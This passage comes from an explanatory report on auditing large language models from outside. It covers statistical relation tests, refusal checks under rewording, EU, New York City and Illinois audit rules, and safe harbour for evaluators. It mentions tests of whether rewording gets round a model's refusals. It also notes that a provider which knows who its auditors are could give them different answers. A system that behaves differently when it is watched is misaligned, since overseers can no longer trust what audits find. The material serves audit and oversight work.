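If 12 of 999 shuffles do so, p is 0.013. The shuffles reuse the same replies, so they require no extra queries. But with B shuffles, p cannot be lower than 1/(1 + B), so an auditor needs at least 999 shuffles to reach 0.001.

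In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a medical question, then told them to answer it in a role. Medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, did not significantly change the replies of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in any of eight tests, while roles such as comedian or child did in five of eight. The seven smaller models' replies changed significantly about as often for medical roles (7 of 28 tests) as for the others (6 of 28). Three or four of the 72 tests would look significant by chance, and all nine models have now been superseded.

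In a second experiment, Rauba and colleagues altered patients' records in ways that should change the medical advice, such as adding a diabetes diagnosis, and in ways that shouldn't, such as changing the name. According to their conference poster, when they allowed false alarms in 5% of the harmless cases, the method detected at most 23% of the changes that should have mattered, and only 4% for GPT-3.5. Either the models ignored those changes or the test failed to detect a change in their advice. An auditor who finds no significant difference therefore can't report that the replies were the same.

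The opposite problem is that, with enough replies, a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and also asked about "R.A. Fisher". The model answered yes 87.0% of the time without the full stops and 94.8% with them. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the second version also changed "great" to "a great man".) With 168,700 replies to each version, the p-value was practically zero, though few users would care about the difference.

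Acharyya and colleagues propose first measuring several harmless versions of the question, then comparing the changed version with the closest one. If the harmless versions get "yes" 85%, 90% and 95% of the time, a version with a different person's name that gets 93% is two points from the nearest, while one that gets 70% is 15 points away. This method suits a test of names, but it can't test whether the model is stable under rewording, because it uses the variation between harmless wordings as its baseline. For that test, the auditor should decide in advance on the smallest difference that matters, such as five percentage points.

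An auditor can also use shuffling to check whether the service has changed. *Don't Change My View* (2025), on auditing models for ideological bias, adapts a method called Prompt Detective, which tests whether a service is using a known system prompt by comparing replies. An auditor could send the same prompts on the first and last days of an audit and compare the replies this way.

### Checking and reporting violations

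People then have to check the apparent violations. In Moshood and colleagues' study of system cards, this check removed most of them. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* separates mismatches that software flagged from errors that a person confirmed, and counts each failing prompt once, however many times it failed. An audit report should give both the flagged and confirmed counts, so readers can see how many apparent violations the check removed.

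The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which applies to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, has the best official description of good testing practice. It recommends large enough samples, measures of significance and statistical power, repeated runs under varied conditions, and disclosure of the settings. Developers must also give the authorities at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Outside auditors would benefit from doing the same, since random examples are more informative than the worst ones. They can keep the rest of the inputs private so the developer can't train on them before the next audit.

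A finding on the stalking claim might read: "Between 2 and 6 November 2026, we tested 300 random pairs of English requests through the public API. Rewording did not get round a refusal in any pair. For requests of this kind, the violation rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence." The report should also give the model's exact version, the source of the requests, the rules for judging replies, the number of discarded pairs, and how often the verdict changed when the auditor repeated a request unchanged. Diakopoulos points out that a developer has less room to dispute the result when the audit's methods are harder to criticise.

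The finding should not call the model "robust". Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence about one kind of change doesn't carry over to others and goes out of date when the model or its use changes.

### What the law asks for

None of the main audit rules in the EU, New York City or Illinois requires a metamorphic test, although EU law mentions robustness and consistency.

| Rule | What it requires | Consistency or robustness tests | Outside auditors' access |
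|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems | Names the qualities but no test | Not covered |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Evaluation of severe risks, usually including evaluation by outsiders | Recommends repeated runs under varied conditions | From an API to the model's internals, depending on the risk |
| New York City's bias audits | Comparison of selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | None | Records of past decisions, or test data |
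| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit of compliance with safety and disclosure rules | None | All materials "reasonably necessary" |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to perform "consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This requirement covers more than giving matching answers to related inputs, but a relation test could supply some of the evidence that a system meets it. The rules for high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

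The Act already requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", meaning severe risks that could spread widely. The code is a voluntary way to meet this duty, but regulators will presume that developers who follow it comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The experts who led the drafting say on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

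Under the code, qualified outside evaluators should get adequate access, including, where appropriate, activations, token probabilities, raw chains of thought and a version of the model with few safeguards. The suggested time for most evaluations is at least 20 working days. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. After release, the developer must also give some independent evaluators free access, which can be through an API. Auditors can apply for this access, but the developer chooses among them using criteria it publishes.

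The EU's AI Office has stronger rights. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. An outside auditor hired by the Office could therefore get far more than API access. But the European Commission says the Office prefers to talk with developers first and keeps these powers in reserve.

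New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of an automated hiring tool within the year before an employer uses it. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A high ratio can hide unequal treatment of individuals, as the equal approval rates did at Galhotra and colleagues' imaginary bank.

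Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models. Similar laws in California and New York don't require them. From 2028, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, entitles the auditor to unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The text doesn't mention access to the model itself.

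The Illinois audit checks whether developers follow their own stated protocols, as the law firm Akerman points out, and the law leaves judging a model's outputs to others. Relation tests would therefore matter mainly if a developer had promised in its safety framework to run them, or had made a claim there that the tests could check. The framework covers only catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An auditor could test whether a model still refuses requests for such help when they are reworded, but bias in a hiring model would fall outside the audit.

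While the Illinois bill was before the legislature, the Senate's Republican leader complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The final law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, and forbids both financial ties between auditor and developer and payment that depends on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Testing a relation against limits fixed in advance would leave less to the auditor's judgement, but the law's call for "generally accepted auditing standards" doesn't require such tests.

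### Terms of service and protection for auditors

Most outside auditors have no such legal backing and use ordinary accounts, whose terms may forbid the tests they need to run. Refusal tests are especially risky because an auditor who sends hundreds of requests for dangerous help looks much like a criminal. If the provider closes the account partway through, the auditor is left with an incomplete sample.

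*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies make two voluntary commitments to researchers who act in good faith and follow the companies' rules for disclosing faults. The first is not to sue them, to treat their work as authorised under US computer crime law, and to waive any terms of use that forbid it. The second is to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, to provide an appeals process, and to restore accounts suspended by mistake. Companies would also run research access programmes that did not exclude studies for being against their interests.

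The EU code similarly protects independent evaluators. Developers who sign it promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing the results. They also promise not to train on evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, which helps keep the questions usable for a later audit. In return, evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, misusing personal data or endangering the public. The developer can delay publication for at most 30 working days after learning of the findings, except in rare cases such as when disclosure would make the risk much worse.

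These promises appear in a passage about evaluators the developer has given access to, so they may not protect a researcher testing the model as an ordinary customer. This is a serious gap because a provider that knows who the auditors are can give them different answers than it gives other customers. A safe harbour would be more useful if researchers could register with a third party, such as a regulator, and reveal their accounts to the provider only after the test.

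### How much an audit certifies

Supporters of outside querying value its independence. In *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and co-author of *Auditing AI*, describes audits as a way to understand a system "without direct access to the internals". By probing a system and measuring its outputs, auditors can find out whether it works as designed, whether the design is flawed, and whether it does harm that its creators didn't foresee. Diakopoulos adds that when a product team examines its own system, "evaluation" is a better word than "audit". He sees audits as a source of information that regulators, courts and citizens' groups still have to act on.

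Critics worry that people will take a passed audit as approval of the whole system. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Ragnedda and Ruiu are more concerned with what audits leave out. They warn of "bias laundering", in which an institution makes a political choice about what a model should predict, auditors measure how well the model predicts it, and the audit then makes the choice look authoritative to the public. They want every important audit to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by errors, and who can contest a decision.

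Relation tests can miss unfair treatment that their relations don't cover. A hiring model that rejects everyone who has taken a year off work could pass a test that changes only the applicant's name, although it would exclude many parents and carers. An auditor could add a relation requiring that career breaks not change the decision, but would first have to decide that such breaks should not count, and employers may disagree.

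The two views are compatible if auditors report on a specific claim and don't give a general verdict. A violation found by an independent outsider is useful even to someone who thinks the model has the wrong purpose, and a pass on one claim doesn't settle whether anyone should use the model. The format of a legal audit can make this difficult. The Illinois auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", and many readers will probably take a yes to mean the model is safe.
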